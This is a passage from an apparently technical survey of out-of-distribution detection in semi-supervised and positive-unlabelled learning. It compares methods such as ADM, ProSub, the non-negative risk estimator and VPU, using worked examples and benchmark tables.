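| AG News, 100 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 75.5 | 76.6 | 79.9 |
| Yahoo, 10 | 40.0 | 43.9 | 46.5 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| Yahoo, 50 | 40.0 | 48.3 | 63.7 | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| Yahoo, 100 | 40.0 | 55.5 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 67.7 |
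| DBPedia, 10 | 42.9 | 55.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 86.5 |
| DBPedia, 50 | 42.9 | 81.1 | 83.3 | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| DBPedia, 100 | 42.9 | 82.9 | 85.7 | 88.3 | 90.8 |

LOS beats the best pipeline in every row, by up to 24 points. Some of that margin exists because the pipelines do so badly. On AG News with ten labels per class, UDA with a confidence threshold scores 35.2%, half of its 70.3% accuracy on ID texts, so it must have flagged almost nothing as OOD.

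LOS also does poorly in that row. With MixText, it is only three points better than a rule that calls everything OOD. On ID texts alone, UDA with LOS distinguishes business from technology with 59.2% accuracy, where chance is 50% and the pipeline reaches 70.3%. With 50 labels per class, it no longer trails the pipeline (84.2% against 82.9%). A wrong posterior harms classification when the classifier and the detector are the same network, because every business story that LOS treats as an outlier lowers the classifier's confidence in the business class.

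### Adversarial disagreement maximisation

The last column of the table shows adversarial disagreement maximisation (ADM), which Chen and colleagues propose as an improvement on LOS. ADM brings back a detector with its own weights, a small network that outputs the confidence that a text is ID. For pretraining, ADM treats the labelled texts as ID and the entire pool as OOD. Blanchard and colleagues analysed this comparison of labelled set and pool, which ranks samples correctly even though many of the supposed outliers are ID.

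ADM then trains the classifier and the detector in turn, with 100 updates each:

1. The classifier lowers its loss on texts that the detector accepts and raises it on texts that the detector rejects, with the detector's confidence as the weight.
2. The detector raises its confidence on texts it already accepts and lowers it on texts it already rejects, with the classifier's loss as the weight.

This follows the paper's explanation, but its printed formula has the opposite sign. Each step moves the two groups further apart, and any text that started on the wrong side moves with the wrong group.

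To catch such texts, ADM compares the detector's confidence with the classifier's loss, scaled to a maximum of 1. A clear ID text has high confidence and low loss, and a clear outlier has the reverse, so the two numbers should differ widely. If they are within 0.25 of each other (0.15 on DBPedia), ADM reverses the direction of training for that text. For example, a story with a confidence of 0.6 and a scaled loss of 0.5 would be accepted at first but then pushed towards OOD.

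Without this correction, accuracy on AG News with ten labels per class fell from 67.5% to 50.5%, below the 54.1% that ADM had reached before the adversarial stage. Accuracy on ID texts alone fell to 50.0%, no better than guessing. The correction lowered the ID confidence of one world-news story, about Aung San Suu Kyi's access to a doctor, from 0.996 to 0.017.

ADM's lead over LOS is largest with ten labels per class on AG News (11 points) and DBPedia (almost 9), and it shrinks or vanishes as labels increase. This is some evidence against the idea that a detector with its own weights must do worse when labels are few, although ADM's detector learns from the whole pool, 20,000 texts on AG News, and not just from twenty labels.

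There are also reasons to discount the lead. The ten-label AG News figure averages three runs with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. ADM's results are sensitive to the 0.25 threshold, and its settings come from a grid search on a validation set with 2,000 texts per class. The search selects settings partly by OOD detection, so it needs labelled outliers, which someone with twenty labelled stories would not have.

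The survey *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) argues that methods of this type have a clear advantage over those trained without OOD texts, even though the OOD texts they train on are unlabelled. It also separates new topics from changes of style, such as formality, which a detector should ignore. This difference is hard to learn without outliers in the training data.

### Measuring the angle to the known classes

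ProSub uses the labels to build a geometric score. The last layer of an image classifier before the output represents each image as a list of numbers, its feature vector z. For each class, ProSub keeps a running average of the labelled feature vectors, called the class mean. All weighted sums of these means form a flat subspace, and the score is the cosine of the angle between z and that subspace. This equals the length of z's projection onto the subspace divided by the length of z.

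Suppose a toy network has three features, with a cat mean of (1, 0, 0) and a dog mean of (0.8, 0.6, 0). The two means span the plane in which the third feature is zero. A dog with features (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) has a projection of length 0.78 onto this plane and a total length of 0.81, so its score is 0.78/0.81 = 0.97. A fox with features (0.3, 0.2, 0.9) scores 0.36/0.97 = 0.37.

A photograph halfway between the cat and dog means also scores close to 1. This is useful because an animal may clearly belong to one of the known kinds even when it is unclear which. But the score cannot detect outliers inside the plane. A rabbit at (0, 1, 0) would score exactly 1, although its cosine similarity is only 0.6 with the dog mean and 0 with the cat mean.

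The number of dimensions outside the subspace depends on the network. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Wallin and colleagues use 512 features and 100 classes. A vector in a random direction then scores about √(100/512) = 0.44, so even a sample unrelated to every known class would not score zero.

Wallin and colleagues justify the score by neural collapse. When a network trains until it classifies its training data perfectly, the features of each class contract towards the class mean. They expect the score to work partly because the network rapidly overfits the small labelled set, which they take as a sign that the labelled features may collapse in the same way.

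Collapse of the labelled features is not enough to make the subspace score a good OOD detector, though. For a network trained on the labels of all CIFAR-100 images, with no exposure to OOD data, the subspace score reached an AUROC of only 0.73 against CIFAR-10. The energy score, a standard measure computed from the classifier's outputs, reached 0.81. In ProSub, with 2,500 labels, the subspace score reached 0.92 and the energy score 0.65.

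The difference comes from self-supervision. ProSub makes a lightly altered and a heavily altered copy of every pool photograph and trains the network to give the two copies feature vectors that point in similar directions, up to a learned linear transformation. This training doesn't depend on which photographs are ID, so photographs of foxes influence the features as much as photographs of cats do. Cosine-based training also suits a cosine-based score. At the same stage of training, scoring by the highest cosine similarity to any class mean reached 0.87, while scoring by distance to the nearest mean reached only 0.70. On two larger image sets, the angle to the subspace did better than the highest cosine similarity by just 0.01 to 0.02.

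### Fitting two Beta densities batch by batch

Each of ProSub's two Beta densities has the form

p(s) ∝ s^(a−1) (1 − s)^(b−1)

with its own a and b. Here s is the score, not the indicator. Exact EM would have to find the maximum-likelihood a and b in every M-step, and no closed formula for them exists. ProSub therefore matches moments: it picks the Beta density with the same mean and variance as the weighted scores.

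Write w for a sample's weight, which is its posterior for the ID density and one minus its posterior for the OOD density. The steps are

m = Σ w s / Σ w

v = Σ w (s − m)² / Σ w

t = m(1 − m)/v − 1, a = m t, b = (1 − m) t

Labelled samples have a weight of 1 in the ID density and 0 in the OOD density. The invented batch below has two labelled and three unlabelled photographs, with π = 0.5.

| Photograph | Score | ID weight | OOD weight | Posterior under the new densities |
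|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cat | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | (known) |
| Labelled dog | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | (known) |
| Unlabelled 1 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Unlabelled 2 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Unlabelled 3 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The ID weights add up to 3.5 and the weighted scores to 2.795, so m = 0.80. The weighted variance is v = 0.0164. Then t = 0.161/0.0164 − 1 = 8.8, which gives a = 7.1 and b = 1.8, a density that peaks at high scores. For the OOD density, m = 0.44 and v = 0.0315, so t = 6.8, a = 3.0 and b = 3.8. The last column comes from Bayes' rule with both new densities. The photograph at 0.60, which was undecided, is now more likely to be OOD than ID.

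An estimate from a single batch is too noisy to use alone, so ProSub moves the stored parameters only slightly towards each new estimate. If the stored a is 10 and the running average keeps 99% of the old value, the estimate of 7.1 changes it to 9.97. ProSub can then update the densities as the network and its scores change, without a pass over the whole pool.

Matching moments removes EM's guarantee that the likelihood never falls, as Wallin and colleagues acknowledge. They compared the fitted densities with the true score distributions on CIFAR-100 and found a close match, both early on, when ID and OOD scores overlapped heavily, and later, when they had separated. The fitting procedure uses only the labelled scores and the mixed scores of the pool.

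ProSub's initialisation also matters. The ID density starts with a mean of 0.83 and the OOD density with a mean of 0.17, and the labelled samples keep the ID density near the high scores. This rules out the swapped solution, in which foxes count as inliers.

Giving the labelled samples full weight biases the fitted ID mean upwards if the network has overfitted them, because their scores then lie closer to 1 than those of unlabelled cats and dogs. If a batch holds seven unlabelled photographs for every labelled one, and half of the unlabelled ones are ID, labelled photographs supply 1/4.5, or 22%, of the ID weight. With a mean score of 0.99 for labelled photographs and 0.80 for the other ID ones, the fitted ID mean would be 0.84, and the model would slightly underestimate the probability that unlabelled cats are ID. The close match on CIFAR-100 suggests that the effect was small there.

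### Sampling the indicator and moving the scores

Training starts with a warm-up that uses only the labels and the self-supervision, and lasts for 50,000 of about 524,000 steps in the CIFAR runs. After that, the posterior affects what the network learns. For each unlabelled photograph, ProSub draws a random number between 0 and 1 and treats the photograph as ID if its posterior is at least as large as that number. A photograph with a posterior of 0.86 has an 86% chance of counting as ID each time it appears.

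Only photographs drawn as ID can receive a pseudo-label, by FixMatch's rule, and contribute to the pseudo-label loss. The draw also decides the sign of a subspace loss, which raises the score of photographs drawn as ID and lowers the score of the rest. Averaged over many draws, the upward push on the score of a photograph with posterior r has strength 2r − 1, which is 0.72 when r is 0.86. When r is 0.5, the upward and downward pushes cancel, much as the 0.5 labels in soft LOE keep a doubtful sample in a neutral position.

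Multiplying the losses by the posterior gave almost the same accuracy as drawing at random (74.0% against 74.1%), and both had an AUROC of 0.97, as expected over hundreds of thousands of steps.

EM fits two densities to fixed scores, but ProSub also uses its subspace loss to move the scores so that they fit the densities better. An image of a fox with a posterior of 0.7 therefore moves towards the cats and dogs. After the warm-up, Wallin and colleagues saw the two groups separate quickly, but a few OOD images ended up with scores near 1. The number of these images rose and fell over time, so the model could recover from some of these mistakes.

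Giving the subspace loss too much weight sharply reduces both accuracy and AUROC. In a tuning run with 5,000 CIFAR-100 labels, increasing the weight from 1 to 10 cut accuracy from 77.3% to 58.8% and AUROC from 0.98 to 0.67.

### What the gains come from

The table gives accuracy on the known classes, followed by AUROC. SeFOSS, an earlier method by the same group, is the most informative comparison because it uses the same self-supervision but sets its thresholds from the labelled data alone. ImageNet-20/10 has 20 ID and 10 OOD classes, and the other dataset names follow the same pattern.

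| ID data and labels | FixMatch | SeFOSS | ProSub |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 92.7 / 0.66 | 91.5 / 0.90 | 92.8 / 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 94.1 / 0.69 | 93.7 / 0.92 | 94.5 / 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 72.0 / 0.46 | 68.5 / 0.79 | 74.2 / 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 77.7 / 0.51 | 77.6 / 0.83 | 79.6 / 0.98 |
| ImageNet-20/10, 2,600 | 94.1 / 0.52 | 92.5 / 0.97 | 93.4 / 0.98 |
| ImageNet-50/50, 5,000 | 69.8 / 0.48 | 69.2 / 0.80 | 71.2 / 0.96 |
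| Tiny ImageNet-100/100, 5,000 | 59.9 / 0.57 | 59.2 / 0.61 | 60.9 / 0.72 |

ProSub beats SeFOSS on both measures in every row, and it beats FixMatch on accuracy in all but one. This is an achievement, because many open-set methods lose accuracy on the known classes when they add detection. OpenMatch has a slightly higher AUROC than ProSub with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. ProSub still makes many detection errors on Tiny ImageNet, where its AUROC is 0.72.

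Only part of this improvement can be credited to the latent indicator. Wallin and colleagues removed parts of the training loss in experiments with 10,000 CIFAR-100 labels. Without self-supervision or the subspace loss, ProSub reached 70.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.63. Adding the subspace loss alone raised these to 71.2% and 0.87, adding self-supervision alone raised them to 78.3% and 0.96, and adding both raised them to 79.5% and 0.98. Most of the improvement therefore comes from self-supervision, which never uses the posterior.

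### Otsu thresholding

Several open-set methods, including MTCF, split the pool with Otsu's method, which researchers originally developed to separate the foreground of an image from its background. It tries every threshold and keeps the one that maximises

(share below) × (share above) × (difference between the two means)²

Suppose two foxes score 0.2 and 0.7, a cat 0.8 and a dog 0.9. A threshold between 0.2 and 0.7 leaves a quarter of the photographs below it, with a mean of 0.2, and three quarters above, with a mean of 0.8, so the between-group variance is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.068. The correct threshold, between 0.7 and 0.8, gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.040. Otsu's method picks the threshold with the larger variance, which puts the second fox with the pets. This error can occur when one group is compact and the other spreads widely. Two Beta densities with different widths can allow for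 that difference in spread.

On CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels, Wallin and colleagues replaced ProSub's posterior with an Otsu threshold on the same scores. Accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.8%, and AUROC from 0.97 to 0.67. A threshold cannot change the order of a fixed set of scores, so the fall in AUROC must come from training. They found that the threshold was too low early in training, when ID and OOD scores overlapped, so many OOD images counted as ID. The subspace loss then pulled those images towards the known classes.

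Half the pool was ID, the share that Otsu's method implicitly assumes, so a mismatch in π does not explain the worse result. But the experiment both moves the boundary and replaces probabilities with hard decisions. A version with a hard cut-off at a posterior of 0.5 would have shown which change was responsible.

### When the assumed ID share is wrong

ProSub does not estimate π. The main runs use the true value, which is 0.66 on ImageNet-20/10 and 0.5 on all the other datasets. A real user would not know this value, and Wallin and colleagues test in a supplement how much using it helped.

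They varied the assumed share on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels. Accuracy hardly changed, while AUROC stayed high as long as the assumed share was no larger than the true 0.5 and got worse above it. With an assumed share of 0.4, accuracy and AUROC were 79.5% and 0.98 on CIFAR-100, 71.5% and 0.96 on ImageNet-50/50, and 60.0% and 0.72 on Tiny ImageNet. Only the Tiny ImageNet result was worse, by about one point of accuracy.

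They attribute the asymmetry to the labels, which help correct mistakes only on ID samples. If the subspace loss wrongly pushes a dog away from the subspace, the classification loss on labelled dogs pulls similar features back, but nothing corrects a fox wrongly pulled towards the subspace. ProSub also deliberately lowers the probability of drawing a sample as ID by adding 0.1 to the denominator of the posterior. If the ID term is 0.4 and the OOD term 0.1, that probability drops from 0.80 to 0.67.

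They advise users to inspect a sample of the pool and then assume slightly less than the share they find. Inspecting 100 photographs from a half-and-half pool gives an estimate with a standard error of five percentage points, so assuming ten points less would usually be safe. This margin matters even more for estimates from methods such as best-bin, because they come out too high when some foxes look like dogs, and ProSub is fragile to overestimates.

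### Four parameters and a small labelled set

ProSub's density model is the reason to think it avoids overfitting. The model cannot memorise forty photographs because it has only four Beta parameters, and these are fitted to the unlabelled scores as well as the labelled ones.

The scores to which the Beta densities are fitted depend on class means computed only from labelled photographs, and on a network that has overfitted those photographs. If the labelled cats are all tabbies, the pool's Siamese cats may score low, and the Beta densities would then fit the scores accurately even though the scores are wrong.

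In Wallin and colleagues' tests, detection depends little on the number of labels. Going from 100 to 25 labels per class on CIFAR-100 lowers accuracy by 5.4 points but AUROC by only 0.01. They report no overfitting or collapse, and performance is generally best at the end of training, whereas a few OpenMatch runs needed early stopping to avoid collapse. Self-supervision trains the features on the entire pool, so a small labelled set influences them less than it would in an ordinary classifier.

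An independent test is less favourable to ProSub. *Let the Void Be Void* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares it, at 25 and 50 labels per class, with the paper's own method, SkipAlign, whose detector has one trained sub-classifier per known class. The reported AUROC is an average over the OOD classes in the pool and several datasets absent from training, so it isn't comparable with the figures above.

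| ID/OOD classes, labels per class | ProSub | SkipAlign |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 6/4, 25 | 88.0 / 0.88 | 92.0 / 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 6/4, 50 | 88.5 / 0.88 | 93.1 / 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 55/45, 25 | 63.6 / 0.77 | 71.6 / 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 55/45, 50 | 69.2 / 0.79 | 75.0 / 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100 80/20, 25 | 55.2 / 0.75 | 67.2 / 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 80/20, 50 | 61.1 / 0.79 | 70.4 / 0.83 |

On CIFAR-100, halving the labels lowers accuracy by nearly six points for ProSub, which has no trained detector, and by just over three for SkipAlign, which has one. On ImageNet-30 and Tiny ImageNet, ProSub matches or slightly exceeds SkipAlign's accuracy, but its AUROC is somewhat lower.

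Network width may contribute to the gap, and the number of labels may not be the main cause. For CIFAR-100, Choi and colleagues used a network with 128 features, whereas Wallin and colleagues used 512. The subspace spanned by 80 class means then takes up 80 of the 128 dimensions, and a random vector scores about 0.79, compared with 0.44 in the original setting. That leaves little space in which an outlier can look different. Consistent with this, the gap in accuracy is widest with 80 classes. Network width can't fully explain the gap, though, because ProSub also trails on CIFAR-10 with only six classes.

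Neither set of experiments isolates the effect of the detector. Doing so would require training the same network with the same losses, once with the Beta densities and once with a learned ID/OOD head, and repeating the comparison at several label counts. The ablations by Wallin and colleagues compare the posterior with a threshold, but not with a learned head.

ProSub can also overfit to the outliers in its unlabelled pool. On Tiny ImageNet, Wallin and colleagues excluded 60 classes from training. ProSub's AUROC was 0.80 for the OOD classes in its pool and 0.71 for the excluded ones, while SeFOSS scored 0.68 and 0.74. The subspace loss trains the network to recognise the particular outliers in the pool, so a model trained to reject foxes and rabbits may still accept a badger. Choi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the subspace itself, because an unfamiliar sample can lie inside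 it without being near any class mean, like the rabbit at (0, 1, 0).

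## How a flexible detector overfits a few labelled samples

A detector with its own weights is easier to study in positive-unlabelled learning than in the setting of LOS or ProSub, because we can write down exactly what it gains by overfitting. Suppose again that cats and dogs form a single ID class, with forty labelled photographs and an unlabelled pool of 10,000, half of them ID.

### Separating the labelled set from the pool

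The simplest detector is a network trained to tell the labelled photographs from the pool, as if the whole pool were OOD. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this gives the right ranking with unlimited data. If the two sets count equally in the loss, the ideal output is p_in(x)/[p_in(x) + p(x)]. *DEDPUL* (Ivanov, 2019) starts from this formula. For a photograph that is certainly ID, p(x) is half of p_in(x), so the ideal output is 0.67. It cannot reach 1 because equally cat-like photographs also occur in the pool.

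With a finite sample, no photograph appears in both sets. A large enough network can therefore output 1 for each of the forty labelled photographs and 0 for each of the 10,000 others, including 5,000 cats and dogs. Its training loss is then close to zero, lower than the ideal detector's. But there are 125 unlabelled ID photographs for every labelled one, so a new cat will usually look more like the cats the network has learned to score 0 than like the labelled ones.

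Garg and colleagues observed this in a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Early in training, the ID images in the pool scored much higher than the OOD ones. Later, the network gave almost the whole pool scores near zero. Stopping in time is difficult without OOD labels. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. When they used true labels to choose the best epoch, accuracy was 78.3% on CIFAR-10 split into two halves and 71.6% on dogs against cats. They also tried a practical rule, which stops training when the loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled data no longer falls. It stopped too soon, and accuracy was 60.4% and 58.4%.

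### The unbiased risk estimator

Calling the whole pool OOD is wrong by a known amount if π is known, so one can try to subtract the error. Let g be the detector's score, positive for ID. Write ℓ_in for the loss on a sample that is truly ID and ℓ_out for the loss on one that is truly OOD. With the logistic loss, ℓ_in = log(1 + e^(−g)) and ℓ_out = log(1 + e^g). The risk, or expected loss, is

R = π E_in[ℓ_in] + (1 − π) E_out[ℓ_out]

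where the subscripts give the distribution over which E averages. Nobody has samples of p_out, but the mixture gives (1 − π) p_out = p − π p_in. Substituting this into the second term leaves only averages that one can estimate:

R = π E_in[ℓ_in] + { E_pool[ℓ_out] − π E_in[ℓ_out] }

If we replace E_in with an average over the labelled photographs and E_pool with an average over the pool, we get the unbiased risk estimator, which du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama introduced in 2014. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) derives the same identity to train a classifier for steering image generators.

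The estimator is unbiased for a detector fixed before anyone sees the data. Training breaks that condition. For the logistic loss, ℓ_in − ℓ_out = −g, so the estimate simplifies to

−π × (mean score of the labelled photographs) + (mean ℓ_out over the pool)

Raising every labelled score by 1 lowers the first term by π. If the detector scores labelled and unlabelled cats and dogs in the same way, the scores of those in the pool rise too, and the second term cancels the reduction. A network that has memorised which photographs are labelled can raise only their scores, which lowers the first term without raising the second.

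Suppose the detector scores +10 on every labelled photograph and −10 on every pool photograph, with π = 0.5. The first term is −5 and the second is log(1 + e^(−10)), about 0.00005, so the estimated risk is about −5. Yet the detector rejects every unlabelled cat and dog. If new ID photographs also score −10, its true risk is about +5, far worse than the 0.69 of a detector that outputs zero for everything. Scores of ±20 would lower the estimate to about −10, so training can keep reducing it by making the scores more extreme.

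A bounded loss limits how far the estimated risk can fall, but memorising the labelled samples still lowers it. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^(−g)) for OOD samples and one minus that for ID samples, lies between 0 and 1. With this loss, the memorising network has an estimated risk of about −0.5 and a true risk of about +0.5.

Sampling noise can also make the part in braces negative. Suppose a detector is fixed in advance, its losses have a standard deviation of 1, and its true OOD part is 0.05. With 40 labels and a pool of 10,000, the standard error is 0.08 and the estimate falls below zero about 27% of the time. With 1,000 labels, this happens about 0.4% of the time. More labels reduce this noise, but a large enough network can still memorise them.

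A bigger pool cannot replace the missing labels. The estimation error for a fixed detector is of order π/√n_in + 1/√n_pool, which is 0.079 + 0.010 here, so even an infinite pool would remove only the 0.010. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves a separate lower bound for each of the two sample sizes, and each holds no matter how large the other sample is. The constants in the bounds are too small to give a useful figure for a real network.

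The derivation also assumes that the pool still has an ID share of π after labelling. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that the estimator is biased when the labelled samples are taken from the pool. Removing 40 labelled ID photographs from a pool of 10,000 lowers the ID share of the rest only from 0.5 to 0.498, but removing 2,500 would lower it to 0.33. This bias is therefore a problem for experiments with many labels rather than few.

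### The non-negative correction

The part in braces estimates (1 − π) E_out[ℓ_out], which cannot be negative. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, therefore replace it with zero whenever it is:

π E_in[ℓ_in] + max{0, E_pool[ℓ_out] − π E_in[ℓ_out]}

Here is the effect on the detectors above and, for comparison, on a correct detector that scores +10 on all ID photographs and −10 on all OOD ones.

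| Detector | Unbiased estimate | Non-negative estimate | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs zero for everything | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Correct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Memorises the labelled set | −5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

With the correction, a detector no longer improves its score by memorising the labelled samples more strongly. But a detector that memorises them still scores the same as the correct one, so the method's success can't be explained by the formula alone.

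The training algorithm is part of the explanation. When the part in braces is negative for a batch, the algorithm of Kiryo and colleagues takes a step that increases it, which lowers the labelled scores and raises the pool scores. This tends to counteract memorisation as soon as it starts. Their theory does not guarantee this for large networks, because its error bound depends on how complex the permitted detectors are and becomes trivial if the network can fit anything.

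Their first experiment isolates the effect of flexibility better than most. They labelled 100 even handwritten digits and trained a detector on these and 59,900 unlabelled digits, about half of them even. With a linear model, the corrected and uncorrected methods gave identical results, so no correction was needed. With one hidden layer of 100 units, about 78,600 weights, the uncorrected method's training risk fell below zero while its test risk rose. The correction stopped the rise and gave the lowest final test risk, below that of a network trained on 100 labelled even and 50 labelled odd digits. Both models used the same labels and loss, so this is direct evidence that the detector's flexibility caused the overfitting.

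In larger tests, they used 1,000 labelled samples and deeper networks on digits, CIFAR-10, newsgroup posts and a numerical dataset. The unbiased estimator overfitted on all four datasets despite a penalty on large weights, and the correction stopped the overfitting. They plotted risks instead of tabulating accuracies, so the size of the gain is easier to judge from later comparisons.

They also tested the corrected method with π set between 0.8 and 1.2 times its true value. Underestimates hurt more than overestimates, and on CIFAR-10 a 20% overestimate worked best. They suggest that a larger π moves the method further from the unbiased estimator, which offsets the bias it introduces. ProSub, by contrast, tolerates underestimates, so there is no general rule about whether to overestimate or underestimate π.

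Recent papers still report this overfitting. In a related setting, *Learning from M-Tuple Dominant Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2025) finds that test accuracy falls once the training loss turns negative, and that stronger weight decay does not effectively fix this. The paper instead clips the risk at zero or takes its absolute value. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) calls such truncation ad hoc and proposes a smoother surrogate that should tolerate moderate errors in π. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) designs another non-negative estimator for pools where the shares of ID and OOD samples are very unequal and the two are hard to tell apart.

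### VPU

The variational method VPU has no subtracted risk and no π in its objective, so it helps to show which part of the problem comes from the subtraction. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start from Bayes' rule solved for the ID density. If Φ(x) is the detector's probability that x is ID, it implies the density

p_Φ(x) = Φ(x) p(x) / E_pool[Φ]

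VPU makes this density match p_in as closely as possible in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Apart from a constant, that divergence equals

log E_pool[Φ(x)] − E_in[log Φ(x)]

The first term penalises a high average probability over the pool, and the second rewards high probabilities on the labelled photographs. Each term is estimated using an average over the corresponding set.

π has not really gone away. If one halves Φ everywhere, the first term falls by log 2 and the second rises by log 2, so the objective determines the posterior only up to a constant factor. To fix the factor, VPU assumes that a set of ID samples with positive probability is certain to be ID, a strong form of irreducibility, and divides Φ by its largest value on the training data. In the earlier example with lookalike foxes, the highest true posterior was 0.83. VPU would stretch that to 1 and a posterior of 0.45 to 0.54,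 enough to change the decision. For unlimited data and typical labels, Chen and colleagues prove that the error rate can rise by at most the missing certainty, here 0.17.

This objective also fails when the network memorises the labelled photographs. When half the pool is ID and the classes are perfectly separable, the correct detector scores log 0.5, or −0.69. A network that outputs 1 on the labelled photographs and 0.0001 on the whole pool scores −9.2, and smaller outputs on the pool lower the objective without limit. Both objectives fail because the network can treat a labelled cat differently from an unlabelled one, so the subtracted risk is not the root cause.

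VPU counters this with MixUp, which trains the network on blends of two images. Each blend combines a labelled photograph, given a random weight γ, with one from the pool, and its target probability is γ + (1 − γ)Φ(pool photograph). The penalty is the squared difference between the logarithms of this target and the network's output for the blend. This keeps the output from dropping straight to zero just outside the labelled set. For example, if γ = 0.7 and the network outputs 0.1 for the pool photograph, the target is 0.73. If the network then outputs 0.05 for the blend, the penalty is 7.2, compared with 0.46 under an ordinary squared error.

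On a Fashion-MNIST task with 1,000 labels, VPU reached 91.3% accuracy with this term. Without it, accuracy fell to 87.2% and the spread between runs rose from 0.4 to 2.9 points. Blending only labelled images with each other still gave 90.3%, which means that much of the gain comes from smoothing in general. Adding MixUp to the non-negative method changed its accuracy by less than a point either way.

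The next table compares VPU with the two risk estimators at 3,000 labels. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then AUROC. "Larger class" is the accuracy of always choosing the more common of ID and OOD.

| Task | Larger class | Unbiased | Non-negative | VPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 classes ID | 70 | 89.9 / 0.955 | 90.8 / 0.961 | 92.7 / 0.973 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 7 classes ID | 70 | 78.6 / 0.918 | 90.5 / 0.945 | 90.8 / 0.957 |
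| CIFAR-10, vehicles ID | 60 | 80.6 / 0.952 | 85.6 / 0.954 | 89.5 / 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10, animals ID | 60 | 72.9 / 0.949 | 85.5 / 0.953 | 88.8 / 0.953 |

With animals as the ID class, the unbiased estimator's accuracy is almost 16 points lower than VPU's, but its AUROC is only 0.004 lower. Its detector ranks images nearly as well, so most of the extra error comes from a misplaced cut-off, which AUROC alone would not reveal.

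Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, because Chen and colleagues gave the two risk estimators an estimated π, and errors in that estimate also shift the cut-off. With the true π, the non-negative method reached 92.1% and 90.7% on the two Fashion-MNIST tasks, within one percentage point of VPU, so VPU's advantage on these tasks comes largely from not needing the estimate.

VPU lost little accuracy with fewer labels in the range tested. On the three-class Fashion-MNIST task, accuracy fell from 92.7% with 3,000 labels to 91.3% with 1,000, and the VPU paper describes the method as robust down to 500. But the 3,000-label runs used another 500 labelled images to choose the regularisation strength and the stopping point. Someone with forty labels could not set aside a validation set of useful size.

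### Discarding the most ID-like part of the pool

Garg and colleagues set aside the most ID-like share of the pool at each epoch and train on the rest as OOD, to keep the best-bin estimate from getting worse during training. When π is known, the same step can train the detector on its own, with weight π on the labelled loss and 1 − π on the loss for the rest of the pool.

The photographs set aside are those with the highest loss when treated as OOD, hence the name conditional value ignoring risk. If 4,500 of the 5,000 photographs set aside are cats and dogs, only 500 cats and dogs remain among the 5,000 treated as outliers, so their share falls from 50% to 10%. A better detector leaves even fewer in the next epoch.

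The quota resembles LOE's, except that labelled samples provide the ID examples and the uncertain group is left out of training. Garg and colleagues prove that, with separable classes and unlimited data, only a perfect detector brings the loss to zero. With finite data, the memorising network also reaches zero, whichever half of the pool is set aside. Like the non-negative correction, the procedure therefore depends on the order in which the network learns. If a cat is set aside early, training does not push the network to memorise it as OOD.

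The table gives accuracy when the true share π is 0.5, both with π known and for the full method, which estimates it. The unbiased estimator had an advantage because it was stopped at its best epoch, chosen using true labels. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained with true labels for the pool, from a separate set of runs.

| Task and network | Unbiased | Non-negative | Discarding, π known | Discarding, π estimated | True labels |
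|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 halves, ResNet | 76.7 | 77.2 | 82.3 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10 halves, fully connected | 64.0 | 63.1 | 66.9 | 64.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 dogs and cats, ResNet | 68.8 | 71.8 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 80.4 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 85.9 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 89.1 |

Discarding gains about five points over the non-negative correction with a ResNet on the CIFAR-10 halves, and roughly one to four points elsewhere. If training stops at the ideal time, the unbiased estimator comes within three points of the corrected one and beats it with the fully connected network. The correction is useful mainly because it needs no stopping rule, and a user has no true labels with which to choose one.

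These experiments provide little evidence about small labelled sets. The image and text tasks all had at least 2,500 labelled samples, and Garg and colleagues varied π but not the number of labels. A supplement tested five small tabular datasets. On the smallest, discarding scored 80.1% with a known π and 86.3% with an estimated π, and the non-negative method scored 83.2%. There is no good reason for an estimated π to beat the true one by six points, so the differences at this size may be mostly noise.

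Another approach is to train the simple classifier as usual and correct its scores afterwards. Ivanov's DEDPUL uses cross-validation to score each sample with a classifier that did not train on it, so the score cannot reflect memorisation of that sample. It then estimates the density of the scores in each set and applies Bayes' rule, using EM to estimate π.

EM normally stays at any share π that fits the pool, but DEDPUL starts at π = 1 and caps each posterior at 1. While π exceeds κ, the largest share the data allow, the cap makes the average posterior smaller than π, so each update lowers π. In theory, π stops falling at κ. The correction adds no trained weights, but it cannot separate samples that the classifier no longer distinguishes. In Garg and colleagues' tests, DEDPUL's accuracy fell substantially as the underlying network trained longer, and even at the best epoch it was only 77.1%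 on the CIFAR-10 halves with a ResNet.

### What changes with several known classes

One can always merge the known classes into a single ID class, and then everything above applies. The adversarial text method ADM pretrains its detector this way, so its pretraining objective rewards memorisation in the same way.

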